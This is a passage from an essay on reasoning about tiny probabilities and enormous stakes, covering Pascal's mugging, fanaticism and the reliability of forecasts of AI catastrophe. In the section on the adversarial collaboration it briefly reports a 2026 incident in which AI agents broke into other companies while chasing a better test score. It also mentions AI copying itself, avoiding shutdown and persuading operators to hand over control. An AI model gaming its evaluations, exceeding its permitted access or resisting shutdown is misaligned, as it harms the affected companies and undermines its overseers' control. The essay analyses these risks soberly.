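
Claims of 1, 10 and 100 become worth 0.5, about 0.1 and 0.01, so the more the mugger promises, the less you should pay. If you instead thought each claim was 99.99% likely to be wrong, a claim of *x* would still be worth *x*/10,000, and the mugger could make up for your doubt by raising *x*.

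The formula seems to deal with both complaints. Suppose the action that might backfire costs $10,000, and you expect spending of that kind to save about 3 lives, with a standard deviation of 10. The estimate that the action will save 10 million lives has an error of 10 million. After the adjustment, you should expect it to save 3.00001 lives, or 2.99999 if new evidence changes the estimate to minus 10 million.

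But this works only because a bell curve makes extreme values almost impossible. A result 100 standard deviations above the average has a probability of less than one in 10²⁰⁰⁰. Suppose excellent trials show that $10,000 spent on a new vaccine would save a million lives, give or take 100,000. With the same prior, the formula gives an estimate of 3.01 lives saved, which no sensible person would accept.

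The protection against muggers weakens if very large values are less improbable. GiveWell's post says you can apply the formula to logarithms instead, which is equivalent to assuming that values vary by factors of ten. Suppose a typical action is worth 1, and both your prior and the error in the estimate have a standard deviation of one factor of ten. A claim of 10¹⁸ then shrinks to a median of about 10⁹, and a claim of 10²⁰ to about 10¹⁰. The averages are nearly four times as large. A mugger can overcome even this enormous adjustment by promising more.

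Karnofsky assumed that the error in a claim is as large as the claim itself. Even then, larger claims can count for more if the tails are even heavier, for example if the chance that an action is worth at least *N* falls only in proportion to 1/√*N*. In a comment on the post, Toby Ord agreed that people should pull rough estimates towards a prior, but said that Pascal's mugging called for a different distribution from the ones Karnofsky discussed.

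The choice of prior matters even for ordinary charities. Another commenter started from an estimate that treating a parasitic disease saves a life for $100, and assumed that this figure came from the most cost-effective 5% of charities doing this work. The typical cost of saving a life is then about $4,500 if the cost-effectiveness of nearly all these charities falls within a 10,000-fold range, but $260 if it falls within a tenfold range.

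Karnofsky thought people usually couldn't write down their prior, and he trusted informed intuition more than a rough formula. Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for the post, defended this view in the comments. He thought maximizing expected value could be the right goal but a bad way to make decisions, because the calculations are too hard to do reliably.

Karnofsky gave more weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of reasoning support, a rule of thumb that is useful for judging arguments about AI. In the formula, one estimate of 10 with an error of 10 shrinks to 0.1, but ten independent estimates of the same kind, combined, shrink only to 0.9. The arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe may be less independent than they look, since many of them assume that AI systems will pursue goals their makers didn't intend. If that assumption is wrong, all of those arguments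 fail.

### Trusting the suspicious mugger

Allowing for error doesn't always make you more cautious. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), Pascal has just lost his wallet to Bostrom's mugger. His friend Arnauld urges him to prepare for the next mugger by considering how badly he might misjudge their honesty.

The example begins with two types of mugger. Given how they look and talk, the trustworthy-looking type has a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of keeping his promise, and the suspicious-looking type has a 10⁻²⁰ chance. Pascal is equally likely to meet either type, and his guesses about which one he has met are no better than chance. Whatever he guesses, the chance that the mugger will keep his promise is therefore the average of the two, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Suppose that every mugger asks Pascal to estimate this chance, then offers him a prize whose expected value, by that estimate, is 1.5 times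 the value of his wallet.

- If Pascal guesses that the mugger is the trustworthy type, the offer is 1.5 × 10¹⁶ happy days. Its real expected value is about 0.75 days, less than the wallet is worth, so he should refuse.
- If he guesses that the mugger is the suspicious type, the mugger has to offer 1.5 × 10²⁰ days to make the deal look attractive. The real expected value is about 7,500 days, so he should accept.

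Pascal finds this bizarre, but Arnauld explains that a very low estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. Pascal objects that if his guesses are worthless, he should ignore them and stick to the average. Arnauld replies that in real life Pascal's impressions of people are worth something, so he should adjust his estimate, though he will probably adjust it by the wrong amount.

The discount for the trustworthy type is only a factor of two, so a mugger who offered a hundredfold return could take Pascal's wallet whichever way he guessed.

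Russell also describes a version in which Pascal has a slight ability to tell muggers apart. Before meeting one, Pascal thinks the right probability is around 10⁻¹⁶, with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, and his estimate has an error of three orders of magnitude. Arnauld says that Pascal should then divide an estimate of 10⁻¹² by 225. A direct calculation from the same assumptions gives a very different answer.

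| Pascal's estimate | Probability he should use | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 9 times lower |
| 10⁻¹² | 2.6 × 10⁻¹² | 2.6 times higher |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 1,500 times higher |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 900,000 times higher |

On these assumptions, Pascal should raise almost every estimate he is likely to make, because the highest possibilities dominate the average. The same is true of Tarsney's uncertainty about the future population.

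Arnauld thinks the lesson also matters outside muggings, when benevolent people must choose between nets that prevent fevers and speculative machines that might help far more people. Nobody is trying to cheat them, but they may still misjudge the tiny probability that the machines will work. A critic is right to tell them to allow for error, but whether they should lower their estimate depends on which mistakes they are likely to make. A critic who expects them to be too optimistic needs evidence of that.

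### Finding out more before acting

Fragility can be a reason to investigate rather than give up. Suppose you think the chance that the action in the first table causes extinction is equally likely to be 1 or 3 in a billion. On average, the action does no net good. But if you could learn from a study which figure is right, you could act only if it was the lower one. With 8 billion lives at stake, acting would then save a net 8 lives in expectation. Since there is a one in two chance that the lower figure is right, the study is worth 4 lives. At the vitamin programme's price, it would be worth paying up to $14,000 for it.

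The same calculation distinguishes fragile arguments from those whose conclusions no evidence could change. A study is worth nothing if you would do the same thing whatever it found. So it's useful to ask an advocate what result would make them withdraw the recommendation. If they can't think of one, they have no reason to pay for research into whether the project works.

Investigation can change minds even about well-studied subjects such as foreign aid, where there is far more data than there is about extinction. GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* reports that GiveWell staff found major problems in one of the most prominent sources of cost-effectiveness estimates for foreign aid, which people had been using to choose charities.

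But this reply has limits. If 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, the study in the example is worth 5 million lives, or $17.5 billion. By that measure, almost any research seems worth doing before almost any action, and there will always be another doubt to look into. Waiting is also risky if the catastrophe might happen first. And the study is valuable only if it can distinguish 1 in a billion from 3 in a billion. For a government programme with effects of around one in 1,000, or a research project that might speed up AI development, people can at least look for signs of harm as the work proceeds.

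Some people would hesitate even when no further research is possible. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* argues that it is unsatisfactory to settle on a best probability and then treat it like any other, because we should be more reluctant to act when we are unsure of the reasoning behind the estimate. That fits how most of us feel about the one-in-a-billion action. An orthodox expected-value maximizer will reply that the probability should already reflect any such doubts, so they shouldn't be counted again.

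### Whether rejecting fanaticism makes things worse

A critic could try to avoid fragile conclusions by never letting tiny probabilities outweigh sure benefits. Wilkinson (2020) argues in *In defense of fanaticism* that this makes our judgements even more sensitive to small differences in probability.

Under a condition that Wilkinson calls Scale Independence, multiplying every benefit by the same amount never changes which option is better. Suppose you accept this and also think that saving 50 people for certain is at least as good as a one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number of people, however large. Then a one-in-a-billion chance can't be better than saving one person for certain either. If it were, we could multiply both benefits by 50, and a one-in-a-billion chance of saving even more people would be better than saving 50 for certain, which contradicts your view. The same argument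 works for smaller benefits, so a one-in-a-billion chance of any benefit can't be better than even the smallest sure one.

Probabilities can be arranged in a row from one in a billion to certainty, in steps as small as you like. If a larger prize could always make up for moving one step down, you could start with a tiny sure benefit and keep trading it for bigger, slightly less likely prizes until you preferred a one-in-a-billion chance of something enormous. You have ruled that out, so there must be a step down that no prize can make up for. If that step were from 1.0000001% to 1%, a 1% chance of saving a galaxy full of people would be no better than a 1.0000001% chance of sparing someone a stubbed toe.

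Wilkinson finds this absurd. In *Summary*, a short account of Wilkinson's paper, Harris adds that it is impractical, because we would sometimes need impossibly precise probabilities to know which option was better. Harris concludes that the argument strengthens the case for efforts that will probably fail but could do enormous good, such as lobbying for nuclear disarmament.

You can avoid the sudden jump by giving up Scale Independence. If saving *n* lives has utility *n*/(*n* + 1,000), which is bounded, then a 10% chance of saving 20 people is better than saving one for certain. But saving 1,000 people for certain is better than a 10% chance of saving 20,000, and nothing changes abruptly as the numbers grow. Wilkinson replies that a scale like this makes sense for money or apples but not for moral value, because saving a person is worth just as much however many others are alive.

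Wilkinson admits that a fanatic's judgements are sensitive too, because raising the probability of a sufficiently large prize from zero to almost nothing can change them completely. He thinks this is less troubling, because the difference between impossible and possible is a difference in kind. For someone who maximizes expected value, the expected value of a given prize also changes smoothly with its probability, but it can change very steeply. The expected value of the action that might backfire falls by 20 million lives when the chance of harm rises by 2 in a billion, and Wilkinson's argument doesn't make anyone's estimate of that chance more reliable. Harris's conclusion about lobbying has the same limitation, since lobbying can backfire.

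### Research in the Indus Valley

Wilkinson's last argument is about someone who knows in advance what they would conclude if they had more evidence. He assumes that an outcome's value is the total value of all lives that ever exist, including past ones. The total includes lives in the Indus Valley civilization, which lasted from about 3300 to 1300 BCE and which we know rather little about.

Suppose you reject fanaticism and think that saving one person for certain is at least as good as a one-in-a-million chance of any prize. Suppose also that you are extremely uncertain how much good or bad there was in the Indus Valley, and that your probability distribution has heavy tails in both directions. Now consider the chance that the world's total value reaches some particular level.

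1. Saving one person makes the difference only if the total would otherwise have fallen less than one life short of that level. If your uncertainty is wide enough, the chance of this is at most about one in three million.
2. The gamble makes the difference if it pays off and the total would otherwise have fallen short. For a level in the middle of your range, the chance of this is half of one in a million, or one in two million.
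3. If the prize is large enough, the gamble also does better at every other level.

The gamble therefore stochastically dominates saving the person, and you have to prefer it. But suppose archaeologists could tell you exactly how good life in the Indus Valley was. Whatever they found would add the same known amount to both options, which shouldn't affect the comparison, so you would go back to thinking the gamble is no better. You have to prefer the gamble now, even though you know you would change your mind after the research, whatever it showed. Wilkinson considers this deeply irrational, and worse than being a fanatic.

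You could avoid this by letting the known value of past lives affect which option is better. But then what happened in ancient Egypt could determine whether you should take a gamble today. Wilkinson, citing Andreas Mogensen's work on cluelessness, points out that we know so little about such distant events that the theory would give us little guidance.

### Russell's reply

In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell shows that a fanatic has the same problem. For example, Lin, who wasted her taxi fare, prefers a ticket for whichever of two separate St. Petersburg games has slightly better prizes. But she knows that once she learned what the ticket paid, whatever the amount, she would rather have a ticket for the other game.

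Wilkinson's argument for fanaticism relies on the principle that one option can't be better than another if you know it would stop being better no matter what you learned. Russell proves that this principle and stochastic dominance together rule out fanaticism, so the argument's premises contradict one another.

Russell finds a similar problem in an argument by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, who say that people who reject fanaticism must let events in distant galaxies affect their choices. The argument uses the principle that if what happens far away is the same for both options, it shouldn't change which is better. Suppose game W creates 2, 4, 8 or more happy lives, depending on coin tosses, and games X and Y have the same probabilities but create one fewer life in each case. W is clearly better than either X or Y. The principle then implies that a W here and another W in a distant galaxy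 must be better than an X here and a Y there.

But X and Y can share the coins that decide W. If one extra coin lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates twice as many as W, minus one. If it lands tails, they swap. Each game still has the right probabilities, and together X and Y always create twice as many lives as W. The principle therefore implies that two Ws are better than something that always has the same result as two Ws. So it can't hold in general if, as the example assumes, the number of happy lives is all that matters.

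A defender of fanaticism can adopt a weaker principle, such as one that requires consistency with what you would conclude later only when there are finitely many things you might learn. Russell proves that, with some further assumptions, this principle implies fanaticism about either good or bad outcomes. But Russell and Isaacs saw no good reason to treat finite and infinite cases differently, and Russell says he doesn't know whether fanaticism is true.

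His examples need an endless series of ever better prizes. Someone who is certain that the future can't contain more than 10¹⁷ lives can therefore maximize expected value without facing those examples. They would still have to decide whether to take an action that might be slightly more likely to cause extinction than to prevent it.

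## Judging the probability estimates for AI catastrophe

People who deny that the probability of AI catastrophe is tiny usually cite an estimate of the baseline risk. So it matters how people arrive at these estimates and whether anything supports them.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nothing justifies the probability estimates for AI catastrophe. They want policymakers to ask for evidence, as you would if someone announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years. A forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past events, by deducing it from a theory, or by having a good forecasting record. They think none of these is possible for human extinction caused by AI.

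### Past events and theories

An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of a reference class, which is a group of similar drivers. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20%, but it would still be good enough for selling insurance. For AI, people have used animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps us estimate how likely anyone is to build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

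A theory can sometimes make up for a lack of precedents. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy a civilization, but astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to large ones. Researchers can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. No comparable theory exists for AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a brain. That assumption is much shakier than the physics of asteroids, and it doesn't help predict whether people could control such an AI.

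A reader of the essay also objected that a 1% estimate of the risk from AI may include a guess about how much safety work other people will do. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids on the assumption that nobody deflects them. But AI is dangerous only if people build it, and companies already try to make their systems controllable because customers want that. If a forecaster says 1% because she expects an enormous effort to prevent a catastrophe, her estimate is no reason to cancel the effort. She could give separate estimates with and without that effort, although few surveys ask for both, so the reader went too far in concluding that probabilities are useless here.

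### Forecasts from judgement

Without precedents or a theory, forecasters have to rely on judgement. The most elaborate attempt to collect such judgements was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Karger and colleagues (2023) report in *Forecasting existential risks* that 169 people took part. About half were experts on particular risks, and the rest were superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they worked through 59 questions, first alone and then in groups, typically for dozens of hours.

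The organizers offered money for good forecasts and for persuading others. The blogger Scott Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill were supposed to lead everyone to similar answers. Instead, they disagreed a great deal about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| | Lowest quarter at or below | Median | Highest quarter at or above |
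|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | almost 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a fairly worried expert's probability estimate is at least 100 times that of a fairly relaxed superforecaster. They also read the participants' explanations and found speculation instead of models. Participants suggested that AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to hand over control, cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, or look for resources in space and leave humans alone.

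The wording of a question can matter even more than who answers it. In another survey, published in 2023, the institute asked respondents for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and the median answer was 5%. When it asked for a "1 in X" chance and listed the odds of some rare events, such as a lightning strike, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Practised forecasters are probably less affected by wording, but the gap is a good reason to distrust percentages from quick polls. Critics also worry that the AI researchers who replied to AI Impacts' survey, which produced the 5% and 10% that Jones cites, were unlike those who didn't.

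Even careful organizers can misreport what they measured. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts to predict how the panel would vote at the end of 2030 on whether AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. On average, they expected 23% of the panel to vote for "rapid", which the institute at first reported as a 23% probability of rapid progress. But someone could be certain that 23% of the panel will vote that way without giving rapid progress any particular probability. The institute corrected its report after critics complained. The question was also about what AI will be able to do, so even a probability of rapid progress wouldn't be a probability of catastrophe.

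### Whether a good record helps

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster's track record doesn't justify trusting their estimate of AI extinction risk without examining the reasoning. A good record at predicting elections wouldn't make someone credible about an alien landing, and in their view AI extinction is just as unlike the events forecasters have shown they can predict.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that a forecaster's ordinary record can't show whether they exaggerate rare risks. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two forecast different sets of events. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that under a logarithmic scoring rule, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, each would need to make around a hundred million forecasts before the better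 one was 95% likely to have the better score. Under the other common rule, the Brier score, each would need about a trillion.

Those numbers are so large partly because the forecasters answer different questions, which makes the comparison depend much more on luck. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough. You could also test someone on rare events alone. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 1,000 unrelated disasters, about ten should happen, and if none does, her estimates are too high. So Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong that nobody could ever detect this bias. In practice, though, such a test would take a long time. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) quotes Nassim Taleb and Philip Tetlock, who doubted that anyone would have the patience or the lifespan for a tournament on probabilities below 1%.

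Short-term forecasting records don't settle the disagreement between the tournament's superforecasters and experts either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and found that the two groups did about equally well overall. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that anyone who insists on using these estimates should prefer the superforecasters', because experts had done worse in earlier research. The tie weakens that advice but doesn't support the experts' 3% estimate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends more tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, but treats accuracy over long periods as an unsolved problem.

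Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and those who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. In the AI safety community, a high estimate can be a way to show commitment. Scoring rules may also push estimates up. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so it's safer for forecasters to choose a number near the top of their range.

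That last effect isn't a bias if you want to calculate an expected value. Suppose you think the right probability is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%. The average, about 0.5%, has the best expected score and is also the number you should multiply by the stakes, even though the midpoint in orders of magnitude is 0.1%.

Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof is on those who want to restrict others' freedom. They object to governments imposing burdensome rules based on estimates that reasonable people can reject, but not to companies and other private decision-makers using forecasts. A donor could therefore accept much of their argument and keep donating. They want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. One reader replied that the policies should also help if the risk is high.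 The reader also asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be so sure that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk if nobody can estimate that risk.

### What ignorance justifies

The economist Tyler Cowen drew a more optimistic conclusion from our ignorance. He wrote that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, and nobody can foresee the effects of AI. He considered every possible future "distant", including the one in which AI kills us, so he thought we should go ahead with AI. Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that "we have no idea what will happen" doesn't imply "it will be fine". He tried three ways of completing Cowen's argument and tested them on a story about astronomers who see a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth.

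Cowen might mean that things very rarely wipe out humanity, so we should assume that AI won't either until someone proves otherwise. But that reasoning needs a track record, and some possible threats, such as an alien starship, don't have one. For AI, the estimate depends on what you count. None of the roughly one hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture killed everyone, which suggests a risk near 0%. But you could instead count the dozen or so times that a more intelligent species replaced its predecessor on the way to modern humans, which suggests a risk near 100%. You'd need an argument to choose between these comparisons.

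Or Cowen might mean that extinction is only one of many possibilities. The aliens could be scientists, missionaries or traders who need uranium. But counting stories can't tell us how likely the deadly one is. If one story in 100 is deadly, counting would put the danger at 1%, and making up another hundred harmless stories would halve it. Finally, he might mean that we should treat a danger as unreal until there is evidence for it. Alexander compares this to early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, because nobody had yet studied it.

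Alexander's own estimate is 33%, and he asks Cowen for a number. He says that you should give a claim you know nothing about a probability of 50%, and that any other answer requires a specific argument. This is a good reply to someone who gets a very low probability from ignorance alone, but the 50% rule is no better. If you know nothing about how AI will develop, you can't give 50% each to extinction, permanent prosperity and little change, because those add up to more than 100%.

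Defenders of the risk arguments can also infer too much from ignorance. *The basic argument for AI safety* claims that reasonable uncertainty requires at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. One reader replied that superintelligence could arrive in any of a great many decades, so the starting probability for any particular decade should be very small. Both sides treat a starting assumption as if it were a finding. To get further, they have to discuss what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving.

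### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in April and May 2023 that tried to find out why people disagree so much about AI risk. The institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried participants were all experts on the subject, recommended by staff at the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by other members of the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. For eight weeks, the two groups read, argued online and talked by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

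Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, a broader category than extinction, by 2100. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said that something other than the arguments had changed their minds. The groups seemed to understand each other, since each could summarize the other's arguments well.

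They also agreed on more than a reader would guess from the medians. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work. Over the next thousand years, the worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to a broader set of outcomes that included extinction, a huge fall in population and widespread misery. They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and doubted that killing everyone would be easy even for an advanced AI. The worried group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived, and put more trust in arguments with several theoretical steps.

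One forum reader thought the sceptics' refusal to change their minds was strong evidence against those arguments. The reader reasoned that long theories about the future are usually unreliable, and that an argument that doesn't persuade people chosen for their forecasting record probably isn't good enough to be an exception. Another reader suggested that worried people have to use long arguments because they are predicting something unprecedented. Both points seem right. Needing a long argument doesn't make it more reliable, but nine superforecasters are a small sample, and their accuracy on questions about 2100 was untested.

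The institute also asked what would change the participants' minds by 2030. One of the best questions was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, the participants expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical pair by about 1.2 points. They would learn very little from the much-debated economic effects of AI. The sceptics cared most about new lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power harmfully, while the worried group cared most about whether researchers were learning to make AI do what people intend.

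A single finding could still change someone's estimate by much more than the average of 1.2 points. Your present estimate must equal the average of the estimates you would hold after each possible finding, weighted by how likely you think that finding is. A discovery that a sceptic at 0.12% considers 10% likely could therefore raise their estimate to at most 1.2%, while one they consider only 1% likely could raise it to as much as 12%.

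The same limits apply to the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into other companies. Sceptics in the study had said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them more than theory. The incident was one, although the agents were trying to get a better test score, and breaking into a company is easier than surviving every attempt to shut them down. People who had thought such a break-in very unlikely may have to raise their estimate of the probability of catastrophe a lot, but those who had been almost sure one would happen sooner or later have little reason to change theirs.

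### How much the disagreement matters

Suppose again that a programme would remove a hundredth of the baseline risk. The table shows how much the programme is worth at each group's median estimate, assuming that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive. This assumption overstates the loss for the two groups in the 2023 study, because the study's question included catastrophes with survivors.

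| Estimate | Baseline | Present lives saved | Most a donor should pay at $3,500 a life | Most the US should pay for American lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 20% | 16 million | $56 billion | $6.8 trillion |
| AI experts in the tournament | 3% | 2.4 million | $8.4 billion | $1 trillion |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 0.38% | 304,000 | $1.1 billion | $129 billion |
| Sceptical group | 0.12% | 96,000 | $336 million | $41 billion |
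| Survey with a list of rare events (all causes of extinction) | 1 in 15 million | 5 | $19,000 | $2.3 million |

If the programme costs $10 billion, the American government should fund it even if the sceptics are right, but a donor who counts only present lives should fund it only if the worried group is right. The first four estimates are all far higher than the probabilities in a Pascal's mugging, since even the sceptics' 0.12% is about 1 in 830. Many of the sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high. So someone who agrees with the most doubtful forecasters in these studies can still have an ordinary reason to support some work on AI risk, provided the work does remove a hundredth of the danger.

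The sceptics' estimates would not justify every proposal. A pause in AI development that cost Americans $1 trillion and removed a tenth of the risk would bring benefits worth $6.8 trillion if the baseline risk were 2%, but only about $410 billion if it were 0.12%.

Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that all the forecasters may share the same bias, and that the true probability could be closer to the one in the bottom row. If so, almost nothing in this field is worth its cost, counting only people now alive. But someone who is confident that the probability is that low also needs a reason.

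### When an argument gives a minute probability

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why such confidence is hard to justify. Suppose a report concludes that the chance of a disaster is one in a billion. That is the chance *if the report's argument is sound*. Writing X for the disaster and A for the argument being sound, the probability you should use is

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

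If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is, then the possibility of a flaw adds one in a million to the risk. That is nearly all of the total risk, which is about a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion.

One in a thousand is a low estimate of how often experts make serious mistakes. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate, based on a statistical model, that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. American scientists expected the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium.

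Their main example is the fear that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth. One safety analysis put the risk from an accelerator at Brookhaven, in New York State, below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error in each would make it 0.3% likely to be wrong somewhere. The accelerator had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the analysis treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, even though nobody would be here to observe the outcome if the Earth had been destroyed. They repaired the argument and still found the risk tiny.

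Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a billion faces the same problem. Suppose they admit a 5% chance that their reasoning is wrong, and would put the risk at 1% if it were. Their overall estimate should then be about 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. Reducing that risk by a hundredth would save, in expectation, 40,000 people alive today.

The possibility of error doesn't justify paying Pascal's mugger. Pascal may be wrong about what is possible, but even then he has no particular reason to think that *this* stranger has magic powers and will keep his promise. How much the possibility of error raises a tiny estimate depends on how plausible the danger would be if the argument failed. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is harmless, but Ord and colleagues reply that *not* dropping it seems just as dangerous, which is similar to Greaves's reply about helping the old woman.

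Allowing for error makes little difference to moderate probabilities, perhaps raising 10% to 10.001%, but it lowers probabilities close to 100%. Someone with an argument that AI is 99.9% likely to kill everyone should reduce that figure because the argument may contain mistakes.

The weak point is the probability of disaster if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what it is, and the 1% in the AI example is the kind of guess that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. This probability can matter less when several independent arguments support the same conclusion. Physicists gave three separate reasons why black holes from a later accelerator would be harmless, and all three would have to fail before there was any danger. A sceptic about AI could do the same, for instance by arguing separately that superintelligence is far off, that people could control it, and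 that it couldn't kill everyone. If each argument had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of all three being wrong would be 1 in 8,000.

### The typical estimate and the average

Bates used a similar chain of steps to argue that the AI risk community overestimates the danger. For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, he surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in the subject. His six steps came from a model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, and he assumed that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human abilities.

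| Step, assuming the earlier ones happen | Typical answer |
|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AGI gets an opportunity to do a lot of damage | 85.1% |
| It permanently takes power from nearly everyone | 57.0% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

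These multiply to 18.7%. But people disagreed widely about some steps, and Bates argued that high and low answers don't cancel out. If four steps have a probability of 60% and the fifth has 10%, the product is about 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% doesn't raise it.

So he ran 5,000 simulations, each combining six answers drawn at random from different people. About half produced a risk below 3%, and about 5% produced a risk of 50% or more. He summarized the results with a geometric mean of the odds, which gave 1.6%, and concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low.

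Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the 1.6%. One gave the example of God tossing a coin to set the risk of extinction at either 3% or 33%. The overall chance of extinction is then the ordinary average, 18%, but Bates's method gives 11%. Anyone placing a bet or calculating an expected value needs the 18%. The ordinary average of Bates's simulations was 9.65%, as he reported in the discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*. Multiplying the ordinary averages of the answers to each step gives almost the same number, 9.74%. Disagreement about the steps therefore lowers the typical result but barely changes the average. The 18.7% was higher only because Bates had used geometric means for the individual steps, and he conceded that changing methods halfway through the table was "a tiny bit naughty".

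Mixing different people's answers also lowers the average if pessimists tend to be pessimistic about every step. When Bates multiplied each person's own six answers and averaged the results, he got about 17%. The 1.6% estimate also depends heavily on a few very low answers, and it rose to about 7% when he removed extreme responses, though a reader wondered whether he had removed only the low ones.

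Other readers doubted that a catastrophe requires all six steps. Any long chain of uncertain steps has a low probability, and six steps at 50% each give 1.6%. If there were ten independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 1.6% chance, the total risk would be about 15%. Bates replied that critics who believe in many routes should publish a model of them.

Bates cares more about the spread of results than about any average. Suppose you hear that your house has a 10% chance of catching fire each year, and then a builder tells you that the chance is 50% for houses wired by a man called Smith and 1% for all others. You would want to find out who wired yours, because you would sell a house Smith had wired and hardly worry about any other. He thinks funders should likewise spend much more on finding out whether the risk from AI is high or low.

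That is good advice if the spread reflects facts somebody could discover, but Bates's simulations can't show that it does. One reader compared two people who both put the risk at 50%. The first believes survival depends on something like a coin toss in 2040. The second thinks making AI safe will turn out to be either very easy, with a 1% risk, or nearly impossible, with a 99% risk. Only the second has anything to gain from investigating, but both would have given Bates the same answer.

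## Choosing a decision rule for tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Some arguments for reducing AI risk still rely on a tiny probability and an enormous stake after you have checked every number. Whether to accept them depends on your rule for ranking gambles. Philosophers have proposed several rules, all with some implications that are hard to accept.

### The devil's trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) illustrate the difficulty with a story in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. You are about to die, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket for 10 years that has a 99.9% chance of working. You accept, and he keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance of working by 0.1% of its current value. After 50,000 trades, you have a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than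 one chance in 10²¹ of working, and you die that night.

Each trade looks like an improvement, but the last ticket looks much worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory must have one of three awkward properties:

- A reckless theory prefers a minute chance of a large enough prize to any sure gain. This is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- A timid theory sometimes refuses to accept a slightly lower chance of winning, however much bigger the prize gets.
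- A non-transitive theory can rank each ticket above the one before and still rank the first above the last.

If your preferences are non-transitive, the devil can take you through all the trades, charge you a fee to get your first ticket back, and start again. Most philosophers therefore look for a better solution.

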